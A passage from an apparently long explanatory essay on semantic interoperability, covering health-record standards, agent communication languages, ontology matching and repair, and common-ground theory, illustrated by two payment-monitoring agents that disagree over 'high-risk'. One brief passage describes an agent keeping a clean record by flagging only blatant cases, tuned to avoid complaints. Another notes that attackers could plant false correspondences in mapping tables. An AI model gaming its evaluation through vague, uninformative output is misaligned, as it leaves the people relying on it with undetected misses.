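| Poor links between coded data and text | 45 | A coded reaction, a cough, with no reference to the aspirin that caused it |
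| Other | 8 | |

Many of these variations didn't break any rules. Optional fields cause particular trouble because a blank can mean several things, and the receiving system can't determine which. For example, the doctor may not have known the answer, or the software may never fill in that field.

Several vendors told the researchers that they had focused more on passing the validator than on what doctors needed from the data. Almost all said they had too few examples to follow. The sample consisted of volunteers and companies that had published their documents, so it may not represent the market. However, D'Amore and colleagues expected records of real patients to have more problems. SMART Health IT's *C-CDAs — What are they good for?*, from the same project, concluded that software, and in many cases people, could not produce a completely correct and unambiguous reading of a randomly chosen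 document.

### Why HL7's formal version saw less use

HL7 had already tried to reduce this freedom. Version 3, which it began to develop in the 1990s, derived every message from one abstract model of health information. The model describes medicine as acts, such as tests, and the people and things that take part in them in various roles. Designers narrowed the model step by step to define each message, which in principle gave the same fact the same structure everywhere.

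Version 3 saw some use in national programmes, but most hospitals kept version 2. The usual explanations are that version 3 was incompatible with hospitals' existing connections, so a hospital that switched gained little until its partners did too, and that programmers had to learn an abstract model before they could send a simple result. With version 2, two hospitals could connect their systems roughly, phone each other about whatever didn't fit, and write a local fix.

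Version 3's formal model didn't settle every question of meaning either. Barry Smith and Werner Ceusters criticised it in *HL7 RIM: An Incoherent Standard* (2006) for confusing events with records of events. The model's most successful product was probably the document format that C-CDA builds on. The 615 problems that D'Amore's group found were therefore in documents based on the model.

FHIR, which HL7 began in 2011, standardises the data that most systems already hold and leaves the rest to extensions. It uses ordinary web technology and is much easier to program. US certification rules for record interfaces also require a core set of data elements, but *Success and Challenges Querying OMOP-transformed EHR Data from Different Healthcare Organizations* describes capturing those elements as only the first step in exchange.

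Results for the people who use the records are still modest. In a recent national survey, *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians*, under a third of family doctors said they often received outside information automatically in their record system. Even those who did frequently found it hard to locate or use. The survey covers all forms of exchange, including older formats, and organisations that share nothing, so it doesn't measure how well FHIR conveys meaning, but it does suggest that widespread adoption of interfaces hasn't yet solved these problems for doctors.

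### Vocabularies for software agents

Researchers tried to give software agents the same kind of infrastructure. KQML, an agent messaging language from the early 1990s, separated a message's content from what the sender is doing by sending it, such as asking or telling. FIPA-ACL, from a standards body founded in 1996, developed the idea further. A message could have the type "inform", the content "payment 4471 is high-risk" and a field naming the ontology that defines "high-risk".

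FIPA also gave message types a formal meaning. An agent may "inform" another of something only if it believes it and intends the other to believe it too. Michael Wooldridge objected in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998) that nobody can establish from outside what an arbitrary program believes, or therefore check whether it follows the standard. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* points out that the ontology field was only a label, with no mechanism for reconciling two agents that didn't already share an ontology.

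Thomas Gruber, whose definition of an ontology many of these projects adopted, had set a more demanding standard in 1993. For him, an agent commits to an ontology if its observable actions are consistent with the definitions. Two committed agents can know very different things, as long as they use the vocabulary consistently. An agent that names an ontology in a message only declares that commitment. Whether B follows its definition of "high-risk" depends on which payments it flags.

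Experiments in a project called Agentcities showed that agents that complied with FIPA's standards still needed extra agreements outside the protocol before they could work together. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* attributes FIPA's limited use on the open web mainly to its complexity and to a poor fit between its agents' extended dialogues and web services, which usually treat each request separately.

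OWL-S, which its developers submitted to the web standards body W3C in 2004, is a vocabulary for describing online services. A bookshop would publish a machine-readable description of the inputs it needs (a title and a card number), the conditions that must hold (a valid card) and the effects (a charge and a delivery). An agent could then find the shop and combine its service with others without a programmer's help. But a shop gained nothing from writing a description until agents could use it, and developers had little reason to build such agents until many shops had descriptions.

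According to the same survey, this lack of incentive was the main obstacle to the Semantic Web, the wider effort to add machine-readable meaning to web pages. Annotation was expensive and nobody had a business model to pay for it. Software that reasoned by strict logic also handled contradictions and gaps badly. In 2006, Tim Berners-Lee and colleagues acknowledged that the idea was still largely unrealised. Schema.org, a simpler vocabulary for things such as products and events, did much better and appeared on over 31% of web pages by 2016. Its sponsors include the major search engines, which can display annotated pages more prominently, so a shop that annotates its prices may get more visitors.

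Today's agent protocols mostly leave interpretation to the language model. This avoids much of the work of annotation, but two parties in a dispute then have no published definition to consult.

### Whether "high-risk" could have a standard

GTINs and LOINC codes mostly identify discrete things that the parties have no reason to disagree about. Neither the retailer nor its supplier benefits from recording tomatoes as beans. But the meaning of "high-risk" affects how much work B must do and how much fraud A suffers, so each has a reason to prefer its own boundary. A standards committee for payment risk, with members from companies like A and B, would have to negotiate between those interests.

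A committee could publish a code for "high-risk payment", just as SNOMED CT has codes for "severe asthma" and for "severe" on its own. But a code doesn't define where severity begins, and *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* reports that coders had difficulty with SNOMED CT concepts that lacked textual definitions. If A and B both adopted a code for "high-risk payment" that left the boundary to the user, they would still disagree about 40 payments.

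The committee could go further by publishing a threshold or a list of warning signs. This would settle many disputes but have the same drawbacks as a contract that defines "high-risk" by a named model's score. Laboratory reports offer a useful compromise because a result can include the measured value, the laboratory's normal range and a flag such as "high". A doctor who would draw the line elsewhere can ignore the flag and use the number. B could report a score and its cut-off for every payment, including those it doesn't flag. A could then look for its 35 missing payments just below the cut-off. It wouldn't find them there if B's score measured the risk that a customer can't pay and A was looking for fraud.

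"Reasonable effort" is harder to standardise because it has no obvious quantity to report. What counts as reasonable depends on what a party knew, what it could afford and how much was at stake. An industry body could list minimum steps, such as three attempts to reach a customer within a day. This would help in routine cases, but parties often choose the phrase to cover situations that nobody thought to list.

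Incentives can spread a standard quickly, but they are less reliable at getting people to maintain the mappings behind it. *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack* describes how over $30 billion in US funding contributed to a rise in hospitals' use of electronic records from under 10% to over 80% in about five years. In *LOINC implementation approaches in academic medical research centers*, nearly half of the 19 responding research hubs had no specific budget for LOINC updates, and only three felt their organisation provided enough money. An agent's operator would face similar maintenance costs whenever its business or the vocabulary changed.

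Conformance tests for "high-risk" would need sample payments with agreed answers. Del-Pinto's panel produced such answers for diagnoses by discussing each case and having an independent doctor settle disagreements. Payment experts could do the same if both companies accepted their authority. The existing tests for trade and health messages offer little help because they mainly check form.

People also catch many errors before they do damage. A clerk phones about an order for 4,000 cases when the shop usually takes 40, and a doctor ignores an allergy entry that makes no sense. Agents that complete a transaction in seconds leave less opportunity for this, unless their operators set limits that hold unusual transactions for a person to review. Such limits would probably catch the order for 4,000 cases, but they would be less likely to catch B's 35 unflagged payments, because B treats those as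 routine.

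## Aligning two ontologies by matching, negotiation and trial

A published vocabulary helps only if both agents adopt it. If they don't, they can keep their own ontologies and build an alignment, a set of correspondences between the terms of the two. A program can find the correspondences by comparing the ontologies (matching). The agents can also discuss which correspondences to accept (negotiation), or guess, start interacting, and correct the guesses that cause trouble (trial).

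A correspondence consists of a term from each ontology and the relation between them, which is usually "equivalent", "narrower" or "broader". Suppose B sorts risky payments into "elevated" and "critical", while A has only "high-risk". If A would classify every critical payment as high-risk, along with some other payments, then B's "critical" is narrower than A's "high-risk". Many programs also attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each correspondence.

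### How matching programs work

The simplest matchers compare names. Some accept only names that are identical apart from capitals and punctuation. Others count the character changes needed to turn one name into the other, which catches pairs such as "authorise" and "authorize".

Structural matchers compare terms by their positions in the two ontologies. They score two classes higher if their parents and subclasses match, even if the names differ. Embedding matchers turn each name, often with its definition, into a list of numbers and pair terms whose lists are similar. This can connect "payee" with "recipient", which share few letters, but it can also wrongly connect "debtor" with "creditor", because the two words appear in similar contexts.

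Matchers that use a language model usually start with a search that takes less computation. If two ontologies have about 3,000 classes each, there are about nine million possible pairs, too many to check with a model one at a time. *Agent-OM* (2023) therefore uses one agent to retrieve candidates and another to match them. LogMapLLM adds a language model to LogMap, an established matcher that also uses logic.

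Researchers score a matcher against a reference alignment, which people have usually compiled by hand. Precision is the share of the proposed correspondences that are in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference that the matcher found. Suppose the reference for A and B has five correspondences. A matcher proposes four, and three are right, such as "payee" with "recipient". The fourth wrongly links A's "high-risk payment" to B's "high-value payment". Precision is 3/4, or 0.75, and recall is 3/5, or 0.60. The F-score combines the two:

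F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67.

The earlier figures for B's flags, 45 of 50 and 45 of 80, are also precision and recall, calculated over payments instead of correspondences. A matcher can score well on correspondences while the agents still disagree about many payments, because one wrong correspondence may affect thousands of payments and another may affect none.

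### The 2025 evaluation

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matchers on common tests since 2004. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 systems and 12 groups of tests. The next results are due at a workshop in late October 2026 (OAEI, 2026).

The table gives F-scores on four of the tests. The first matches mouse anatomy with human anatomy. The second covers 21 pairs of small ontologies about organising conferences. The last two each match a pair of large medical vocabularies, one for diseases in general and the other for tumours.

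| System | Anatomy | Conferences | Diseases | Tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical names only | 0.77 | 0.53 | – | – |
| LogMap | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| LogMapLLM | 0.90 | – | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Agent-OM | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Matcha | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

LogMap did slightly better with language models than without them on all three tests that both versions entered. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes a version of Agent-OM with commercial language models and a cheaper one with open models. Agent-OM did very well on anatomy and very badly on tumours, so a good score on one pair of ontologies is weak evidence of how well a system will do on another. The anatomy test has been in use since 2007 with a public reference alignment, so a language model may have seen some of the answers in training.

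Most of the matches in Anatomy are also easy to find. A program that accepts only identical names finds 62% of the reference correspondences, and almost everything it proposes is correct. When the organisers left out these trivial matches, Matcha found 82% of the rest, Agent-OM 70% and LogMap 60%. These harder matches are the ones that matter to two companies that developed their systems separately. *LLM Driven Justified Ontology Alignment* (2026) found that language models propose good correspondences mainly between terms with similar names, and have more trouble telling related meanings apart.

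Most of the tests cover only equivalent terms. One new test also covered broader, narrower and overlapping terms, and the best of three systems reached an F-score of 0.20. Some correspondences between the conference ontologies need several terms. For example, an "accepted paper" in one ontology is a "paper" whose decision is "acceptance" in another. Matcha was the only system to enter the test of these complex correspondences, and none of the ones it proposed were right. A and B could easily need a complex correspondence too, since A's "high-risk" might cover B's "critical" payments plus the "elevated" ones that go to new suppliers.

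The reference alignments are also open to question. For the conference ontologies, the organisers have a second version that records the share of people who agreed with each correspondence. Counting a correspondence as correct if at least half of them agreed raised Agent-OM's F-score from 0.63 to 0.68, with no change in the system's output.

A matcher can refer doubtful cases to a person. The organisers simulated this with a program that has the reference alignment and gives wrong answers at a chosen rate. On the conference test, the matcher ALIN scored 0.67 without help and 0.79 with perfect answers, but only 0.57 when 30% of the answers were wrong. Two companies using this method therefore need someone who reliably understands both ontologies.

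### Logical repair and its limits

Some wrong correspondences contradict each other. Suppose A's ontology states that no payment is both "high-risk" and "routine", and a matcher classifies B's "critical" as narrower than both. Any critical payment would then have to be both high-risk and routine, so none could exist. A reasoner, a program that derives logical consequences, can detect this. A repair program then removes one of the two correspondences, typically the one with the lower confidence.

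Two merged ontologies are consistent if some possible situation makes all their statements true together. They are coherent if, in addition, every class could have members. If the class "critical" cannot have any members, the merged ontologies are incoherent but may still be consistent, because a situation without critical payments could satisfy every statement.

*Consistency Is Not Coherence* (Rovai, 2026), a workshop paper, shows how much damage a consistency check alone can miss. It aligns IES, a vocabulary that British defence and security systems use to exchange information, with HQDM, a data model for Britain's planned "digital twin" of its infrastructure. Thirteen correspondences from a hand-made list, read as equivalences, gave a consistent result but left 100 IES classes, including "witness" and "customer", unable to have members. They also implied 218 new statements within a single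 ontology, for example that every IES "investigation" is a "state".

A single correspondence caused all 100 empty classes. Its HQDM target was one of 39 classes, out of HQDM's 229, that could have no members even before the merge. Rovai's method, orientation search, keeps the experts' pairs and looks for the strongest safe relation between the terms in each pair. It first declares the IES term narrower than the HQDM term, moving to a more general HQDM term if that causes damage. It then tries to add the reverse relation, which would make the two terms equivalent. Eight of the thirteen pairs ended up as equivalences. For most of the others, the reasoner's output gave a specific reason to keep the relation one-way. For example, HQDM counts activities as "individuals", while IES keeps events separate from "entities", so IES's "entity" is narrower than HQDM's "individual".

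A coherent alignment can still be wrong. In the OAEI results, LogMap's alignments of the 21 conference pairs were all coherent, yet about a quarter of their correspondences were wrong. The best-scoring system, ALIN, produced seven incoherent alignments.

A wrong alignment can pass a coherence check because the reasoner works only from the statements in the two ontologies, which usually fit many interpretations. Suppose each agent's ontology contains only two kinds of payment, "high-risk" and "routine", and states that no payment is both. Linking each class to the class of the same name is coherent, but so is linking each agent's "high-risk" to the other's "routine", because the two ontologies have the same structure. To tell these alignments apart, a reasoner would need the agents' verdicts on actual payments. With the 1,000 payments of the original example, the sensible alignment would produce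 contradictions on 40 payments and the swapped one on 960. Getting those verdicts requires testing the agents on shared cases as well as comparing their ontologies.

Ontologies often contain too few statements to expose even errors that a person would find obvious. IES, for example, does not state that any two classes exclude each other. When Rovai gave LogMap's repair tool the correct class pairs, the tool returned a coherent alignment but reversed the relation between "individual" and "entity". The reversal implies that every activity HQDM recognises is an IES entity, which contradicts how IES uses the word, and no check caught the error. Rovai gives the same caveat about orientation search, which certifies the logical form of a correspondence but not its truth.

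Names can mislead any kind of matcher. An IES "event" lasts for some time and has participants, so its correct counterpart in HQDM is "activity", because HQDM uses "event" for an instantaneous boundary. LogMap and both language models that Rovai tested paired the two "events" anyway. The first model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered six of twelve questions correctly, and the second, a version of it with extra training on IES, answered seven. A larger model might well avoid this error, especially if it read the definitions. The mismatch between A's and B's "high-risk" would be harder to catch, because their definitions could match as well as their names.

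### Negotiating over correspondences

The agents can also settle on an alignment themselves. In 2007, Loredana Laera, Valentina Tamma and colleagues proposed that agents do this by arguing for and against each correspondence. Each argument rests on one kind of reason, such as similar names, similar structure or shared examples. Each agent ranks these kinds of reason and disregards an attack on an argument if it ranks that argument's kind of reason above the attack's. The agents adopt the correspondences that survive under both rankings.

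For example, A proposes that their "high-risk" classes are equivalent because the names match. B objects that A's class includes first payments to new suppliers and B's does not. If both agents rank names above structure, the objection fails and they adopt a wrong correspondence. If B ranks structure higher, they adopt no correspondence, which is safer but leaves the contract without a usable term. The procedure guarantees an outcome that both agents accept by their own standards, but those standards can be poor.

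Terry Payne and Tamma developed a dialogue in 2014 for agents that each know different correspondences and prefer not to reveal all of them. One agent proposes a correspondence and states its confidence in it. The other accepts it, rejects it or proposes an alternative, and they choose between competing correspondences by combining their confidence in each. Limited disclosure suits companies that treat their ontologies as trade secrets, but it also means an agent may withhold a correspondence that would have exposed a mistake.

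Jurriaan van Diggelen and colleagues designed a three-layer scheme in which agents discuss a term only when they need it. In the first layer, they communicate with terms they already share. If agent B needs to report a "critical" payment and agent A doesn't know the term, B moves to the second layer and defines it in shared terms. If the agents don't share enough terms to define it, B moves to the third layer and shows A examples of payments that are critical and payments that are not. Most messages use only the first layer, so the agents avoid aligning thousands of terms they will never use.

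*Ontology-based Semantic Interaction for Internet of Agents* (2026) proposes adding negotiation to current agent protocols. Zhang, Wang and colleagues submitted it in April to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is a working draft, not an adopted standard, and expires on 23 October 2026.

Under the draft, each message carries a "semantic profile" that identifies an ontology and its version, the capability the sender needs and the intended goal. A profile can also tie a term to one sense. For example, it can specify that "LLM" in a translation task means a large language model and not a Master of Laws degree. Before starting a task, the agents must compare their ontologies:

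- If both use the same ontology in compatible versions, they have a direct match and can proceed.
- If they use different ontologies but have a table of correspondences, they have a mapped match and can translate.
- Otherwise there is no match, and they must refuse the task or fall back on another method.

The agents must keep the profile stable throughout the task, or record a new one if they renegotiate. This would give an auditor much more information than the text of a message. But a direct match, like the ontology field in FIPA-ACL, only establishes that both agents name the same ontology.

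The mapped match has more specific weaknesses. In the draft's example, a table maps "report-summary" in a radiology ontology to "note-summarize" in a clinical one, with a confidence of 0.91. The table has no field for whether the terms are equivalent or one is narrower. This matters because a program that summarises clinical notes may not suit X-ray reports. The confidence score may combine names, structure and past success, so two programs could easily give different figures. If several mappings are possible, each agent should first follow its own local policy, so the two agents could choose different ones. Zhang and colleagues also warn that attackers could plant false correspondences, and advise agents to check where a table came from before using it in critical tasks.

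To negotiate, agents must already share a meta-language, which is a language for talking about terms. *Vocabulary Alignment in Openly Specified Interactions* (Chocron and Schorlemmer, 2017) gives this as a reason to look for another approach. If A proposes that "critical" is narrower than "high-risk", B has to understand "narrower" as A does. They could check by discussing that word, but the same doubt would apply to the words they used to discuss it.

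This regress is fairly harmless for the formal part of the meta-language, because programmers can build in three relations and a few moves, and logic determines what an agent may infer from "narrower". It is more serious for the definitions and reasons that agents exchange, which contain words such as "unusual" or "new supplier". Language-model agents can negotiate in English with little preparation, but their meta-language is then as vague as the contract they are discussing. Van Diggelen's third layer avoids the problem by replacing words with examples, provided both agents can examine the same ones.

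### The waiter and the customer

In 2012, Manuel Atencia and Marco Schorlemmer suggested that agents could do without a meta-language if they both know how a task should go. In their example, an English-speaking customer orders drinks from an Italian waiter. Neither knows the other's words, but both know that the waiter asks what the customer wants, the customer names a drink, and some drinks lead to another question. A guess at a word's meaning that breaks this sequence is probably wrong. After enough orders, they settle on translations that work.

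In that version, both agents had to follow the same fixed sequence of steps. Chocron and Schorlemmer replaced the sequence with rules about what may or must happen, which leave more freedom. For instance, the customer may name a drink only right after the waiter's question, an order can't include both beer and wine, and the waiter must at some point ask the size of a beer. Suppose the customer says "beer". The waiter then works as follows:

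1. For each English word, the waiter keeps a weight for every Italian word it might mean. The weights add up to 1 and start out equal.
2. The waiter checks which Italian words the rules would allow the customer to say at this point. *Birra*, *vino* and *acqua* are possible. *Media* and *piccola*, the two sizes, are not, because they may only follow the question about size.
3. The waiter raises the weight of each possible reading by 30% and lowers the weight of each impossible one by 30%, then rescales them to add up to 1.
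4. From the possible words, the waiter picks the one with the highest weight, choosing at random if there is a tie, and keeps to that reading for the rest of the conversation.
5. The conversation continues until it reaches a satisfactory end, hits a limit on its length or produces a word with no possible reading. The waiter carries the weights over to the next one.

If those five Italian words were the only candidates, each would start at 0.20. After one "beer", the three drinks would rise to about 0.25 and the two sizes would fall to about 0.13. One order can't distinguish beer from wine or water, but other rules and tasks can. If beer is the only drink that leads to a question about size, a waiter who reads "beer" as *acqua* will eventually find that the conversation makes no sense.

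This simple version sometimes penalizes a correct reading. Suppose the customer says "water", the waiter takes it for *vino*, and the customer then says "beer". *Birra* now looks impossible because nobody may order both beer and wine, so the waiter lowers the weight of the correct reading. In a second version, the waiter uses the broken rule to decide which weights to lower. If the rule concerns two of the customer's words, the waiter lowers the weights of both readings, each in proportion to his confidence in the other. If a reading breaks a rule about one word alone, its weight drops to zero.

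Chocron and Schorlemmer tested both versions with ten-word vocabularies and randomly generated rules, repeating each experiment ten times. The table shows how many conversations the agents needed to reach an F-score of 0.8, or roughly eight of the ten words matched correctly.

| Rules in each protocol | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple version | not within 200 | 187 | 101 | 47 |
| Reasoning version | 139 | 87 | 57 | 33 |

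The agents learned faster when there were more rules, because each rule excludes some wrong readings. Learning slowed as the agents improved, since they learn from misunderstandings and had fewer of them. The agents could also start from an imperfect alignment, such as a matcher's output, and repair it. But checking the rules takes a lot of computation, and a planned test with 80 words was too slow to repeat often enough.

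A business would not want its agents to make their early mistakes on real orders. In *Vocabulary Alignment in Openly Specified Interactions*, the journal version of the study, Chocron and Schorlemmer (2020) suggest that agents rehearse with each other before real dealings start. They also describe agents that learn significantly faster, and others that choose what to say to learn more.

The method assumes that each word has exactly one counterpart, which rules out matching "high-risk" with both "elevated" and "critical". It also assumes that the two agents' rules permit the same conversations after translation, and that the agents use their words consistently across tasks, obey the rules and do not leave a conversation early. A partner that breaks the rules, by mistake or to gain an advantage, would teach the other agent false translations.

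Even under these assumptions, the agents learn only the role a word has in the conversation. The waiter learns that "beer" is the drink that leads to a question about size. The customer may expect ale and the waiter may bring lager, even though every message followed the rules of the conversation. Similarly, A could work out which of B's words means "high-risk" from the rule that the retailer must respond to it by holding the payment. But the rule is the same however B decides which payments are high-risk, so A can't learn B's criteria from it.

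### Repairing an alignment through use

In Jérôme Euzenat's 2017 paper *Interaction-Based Ontology Alignment Repair with Expansion and Relaxation*, agents discuss particular objects, so their errors can concern which objects a word covers. Each object has a few yes-or-no features. Four agents each sort the objects by these features, taking the features in a different order and leaving one out. The agents don't know how the others define their classes. They start with random correspondences between their classes, except that the most general classes, which contain every object, are correctly linked.

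In each round, one agent picks an object and asks another to classify it. The second agent uses a correspondence to express its answer as one of the first agent's classes. The round succeeds if the first agent's own class for the object falls within that answer. It fails if the two classes exclude each other, and the first agent then changes the correspondence. Euzenat ran 10,000 rounds for each repair method and averaged the results of ten runs.

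| Repair method | Success | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting correspondences) | 24% | 11% | 89% |
| Delete the faulty correspondence | 99% | 100% | 7% |
| Best basic method | 99% | 86% | 48% |
| Best basic method with expansion | 96% | 71% | 76% |
| Best basic method with relaxation | 98% | 100% | 44% |
| Best basic method with both | 96% | 100% | 71% |

Deletion gave almost perfect success but left the agents with very little common vocabulary, an average of six correspondences compared with 86 in the correct alignment. Four agents form six pairs, so presumably only the link between the most general classes remained in each pair. The agents had learned to classify everything as an object, which is always correct but uninformative, like a monitoring service describing every transaction as "a payment".

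The best basic method replaces a faulty correspondence with weaker ones that the failure has not disproved. Suppose B assumes that all its "elevated" payments are high-risk for A, and one turns out not to be. B could keep the assumption for subclasses of "elevated" that don't contain that payment. It could also link "elevated" to a broader class in A's ontology that includes both high-risk and routine payments. This method kept much more of the useful vocabulary and raised recall to 48%.

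The agents hardly ever failed, but 14% of what they had learned was still wrong. Euzenat found that some wrong correspondences can survive indefinitely, although earlier work had reported that agents would eventually remove them all. They survive because other correspondences "shadow" them. An agent always uses the most specific correspondence that fits the object, so if a general one is wrong only in cases that a more specific one handles correctly, the error never causes a failure.

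Suppose B has a general rule that A regards all foreign payments as high-risk, which is false for small payments to regular suppliers. B also has a specific rule that A regards these small payments as routine. B applies the specific rule whenever it fits, so all its answers are correct and the two agents never detect that the general rule is false. The error would appear if somebody deleted the specific rule, or if another program applied the general rule to every foreign payment.

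Euzenat tested two changes, expansion and relaxation. With expansion, an agent that removes a correspondence without a replacement adds a random new one, avoiding any it has already discarded. This raised recall to 76%, because agents could find correspondences missing from the starting set, but it also introduced more undetected errors. With relaxation, an agent skips the most specific correspondence 20% of the time and tries a more general one. Shadowed errors, which the more specific correspondences had hidden, then cause failures, so the agents can remove the faulty correspondences. All repair methods reached 100% precision with relaxation.

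The combination found 71% of the correct alignment without errors, but 4% of rounds failed instead of 1%. Recall stopped at 71% partly because the agents change a correspondence only after a failure, so once all their correspondences are correct, they stop learning new ones.

These agents have one large advantage over A and B. Both see the object and agree on its features, so the one who asked can always check the answer. A payments company and a retailer, by contrast, often hold different information about the same payment.

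### Conventions among language models

Groups of language models can also develop common words through repeated interaction. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had pairs of agents choose a name from a fixed list. Both agents gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole populations settled on a single name without central instruction. A large enough minority that always used a different name could make the rest switch to it.

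This is good evidence that language-model agents can coordinate on which words to use. It says little about whether they share meanings, because the names in the game didn't refer to anything and any match counted as a success. When A and B both wrote "high-risk" in the contract, they too had agreed only on the word. The influence of committed minorities matters more in practice, because if agents pick up usage from each other, the operator of many agents might be able to shift an industry's vocabulary in its own favour.

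Experiments in which words refer to things come closer to the problem of shared meaning. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), Kouwenhoven and colleagues had people and language models play a game in which one player describes an item in an artificial language and the other has to identify it. Pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs all developed usable vocabularies, though the languages that suited models differed slightly from those that suited people. To succeed, both players must connect a word to the right item, at least among the items in the game.

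### Trial and error with the payment contract

Suppose A and B tried to fix their contract through use. A reviews each payment that B flags to decide whether to stop it. A accepts 45 of the 50 flags and rejects five. B treats the rejections as failures and narrows its concept until it no longer flags payments of that kind. From then on, A accepts every flag, and both logs show only successes.

B still misses the same 35 payments, because A never looks at a payment that B lets through. Like Euzenat's agents, the two end up with full precision, low recall and no more failures to learn from. This situation would last until one of the 35 turned out to be a fraud, which could take months, and even then the companies might attribute the fraud to bad luck.

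A long record of successful dealings is good evidence only about differences that would have caused a failure someone noticed. People notice when the wrong groceries arrive, so years of orders without complaints make a misunderstanding unlikely. The same number of years without complaints under a monitoring contract is much weaker evidence, because failures there are easier to miss. The record is also evidence only about the cases that came up. If a thousand customers all order beer, the waiter still can't tell whether they mean the same thing by "water" as he does.

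An agent can also get a clean record by being vague. If a contract penalises wrong answers but not uninformative ones, B does best to flag only the most blatant cases. It could do this without intent to deceive, because its operator tuned it to reduce complaints.

One remedy, based on relaxation, is for B to occasionally send A a payment that B considers routine. About one in 27 of the payments that B doesn't flag is high-risk by A's standard, so A would probably find one within the first few dozen it received. The companies would have to pay someone to review payments that look fine, and A would have to record its own verdict before seeing B's.

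## How speakers establish common ground, and whether agents do

People usually rely on each other's words without first testing them on sample cases, and fix misunderstandings as they come up in conversation. Common ground is what the parties to a conversation take for granted and take each other to take for granted. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed the standard formal account of it in the 1970s, and the psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people build it turn by turn. Agents based on language models also converse, so they might reach shared semantics the same way.

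### Assertions and possible worlds

Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, describes presupposing something as taking it for granted, or at least acting as if one does, as background that the others share. The definition can apply to software because an agent doesn't need beliefs to act as if it takes something for granted.

At any point in a conversation, some possible worlds (ways things could be) fit everything the participants presuppose. Stalnaker calls these worlds the context set. An assertion is a proposal to remove from this set the worlds where it is false. If the listeners accept it, its content becomes part of the common ground and later remarks can build on it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* explains in summarizing his early papers.

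Suppose A asks B about payment 4471 without knowing whether the supplier is new or whether the amount is large, which leaves four possible worlds. As in an earlier example, A counts any first payment to a new supplier as high-risk, while B counts only a large one. B reports that the payment is not high-risk, and A accepts this.

| World | Supplier | Amount | Under B's reading | Under A's reading |
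|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New | Large | Removed | Removed |
| 2 | New | Small | Open | Removed |
| 3 | Regular | Large | Open | Open |
| 4 | Regular | Small | Open | Open |

A now acts as if the supplier is a regular one. If world 2 is the actual world, A is relying on something false, although B's report was true under B's reading. In Stalnaker's model, something is common ground only if it holds in every world that at least one participant has not ruled out. B has not ruled out world 2, so "the supplier is a regular one" isn't common ground, even though A treats it as such.

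Stalnaker calls a context defective when the participants presuppose different things. Participants notice many defects quickly. If Bob is holding his baby daughter and Alice asks how old "he" is, Bob can correct her. Others can go unnoticed, and nothing in A's acceptance would alert B to this one.

Speakers also add to the common ground without asserting anything. If Alice says she has to pick up her sister at the airport, Bob will usually accept that she has a sister, even if he had never heard of one. This is called accommodation, and it works because Bob can tell what Alice is presupposing and trusts her to know. It fails if he can't tell what she is presupposing. If Alice gestures vaguely towards several women and says "she is the senior senator from California", Bob knows she has someone in mind but not whom. An instruction to flag payments "under the usual definition" would put B in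 the same position. If B then picked a plausible definition and carried on, it would hide a defect that had been obvious.

A proposition can be common ground even if the speakers don't believe it. Alice may refer to "the man drinking a martini" when Bob knows the glass contains mineral water, and Bob may leave this uncorrected because he can tell whom she means. Stalnaker therefore defines a proposition as common ground when everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. A and B could likewise accept a named model's score as their test for "high-risk" even if both consider the model mediocre.

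### Infinite layers of knowledge

The "and so on" in that definition goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who defined common knowledge in his 1969 book *Convention*. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Lewis used the idea to explain how people can have conventions they never explicitly agreed on. As *Saying what you mean in dialogue* (Garrod and Anderson, 1987) summarises his account, conventions arise where a community repeatedly faces the same coordination problem. Drivers keep to the right because they expect others to, and speakers use a word in the usual way for much the same reason.

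A public event can create all the layers at once. If the lights go out while two people are sitting in a room together, each sees it happen and knows that the other does too. Agents that exchange messages over a network don't share a setting like this. The coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978, shows why that can matter.

Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if both attack, but a general who attacks alone loses badly. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may catch any messenger. The first general sends a message proposing an attack at dawn, but won't attack until he knows it arrived. The second general sends a confirmation, but he doesn't know whether it arrived, so he needs a confirmation of the confirmation.

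No number of messages solves this. Suppose some plan worked, and consider the successful attack that needed the fewest deliveries. The general who sent the last message attacked without knowing whether it had arrived, so he would have attacked even if the enemy had caught the messenger. The other general must then attack without that message too, or the first would be alone. The plan therefore works with one fewer delivery, which contradicts the assumption that this attack needed the fewest. The generals could coordinate only if they already had a plan that required no messages, and they didn't start with one.

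Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses generalised this in 1990. They count a program as knowing a fact if the fact holds in every situation compatible with the program's own records. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, they prove that under any correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. *Common knowledge revisited* recounts their proof that if delivery isn't guaranteed, messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been common knowledge without them.

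These results apply to plans that must never leave one general alone. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that even for parties who accept some risk, a large number of confirmations isn't always enough. The following version uses A and B, with made-up figures.

On rare days a new kind of fraud appears, and only A learns of it. If both agents switch to an emergency rule that day, each gains 1,000 euros. An agent that switches alone loses 1,500, and one that keeps the ordinary rule gains nothing. When the fraud appears, A's computer automatically notifies B's. B's computer confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. If 1% of messages fail, the computers send 100 messages on average.

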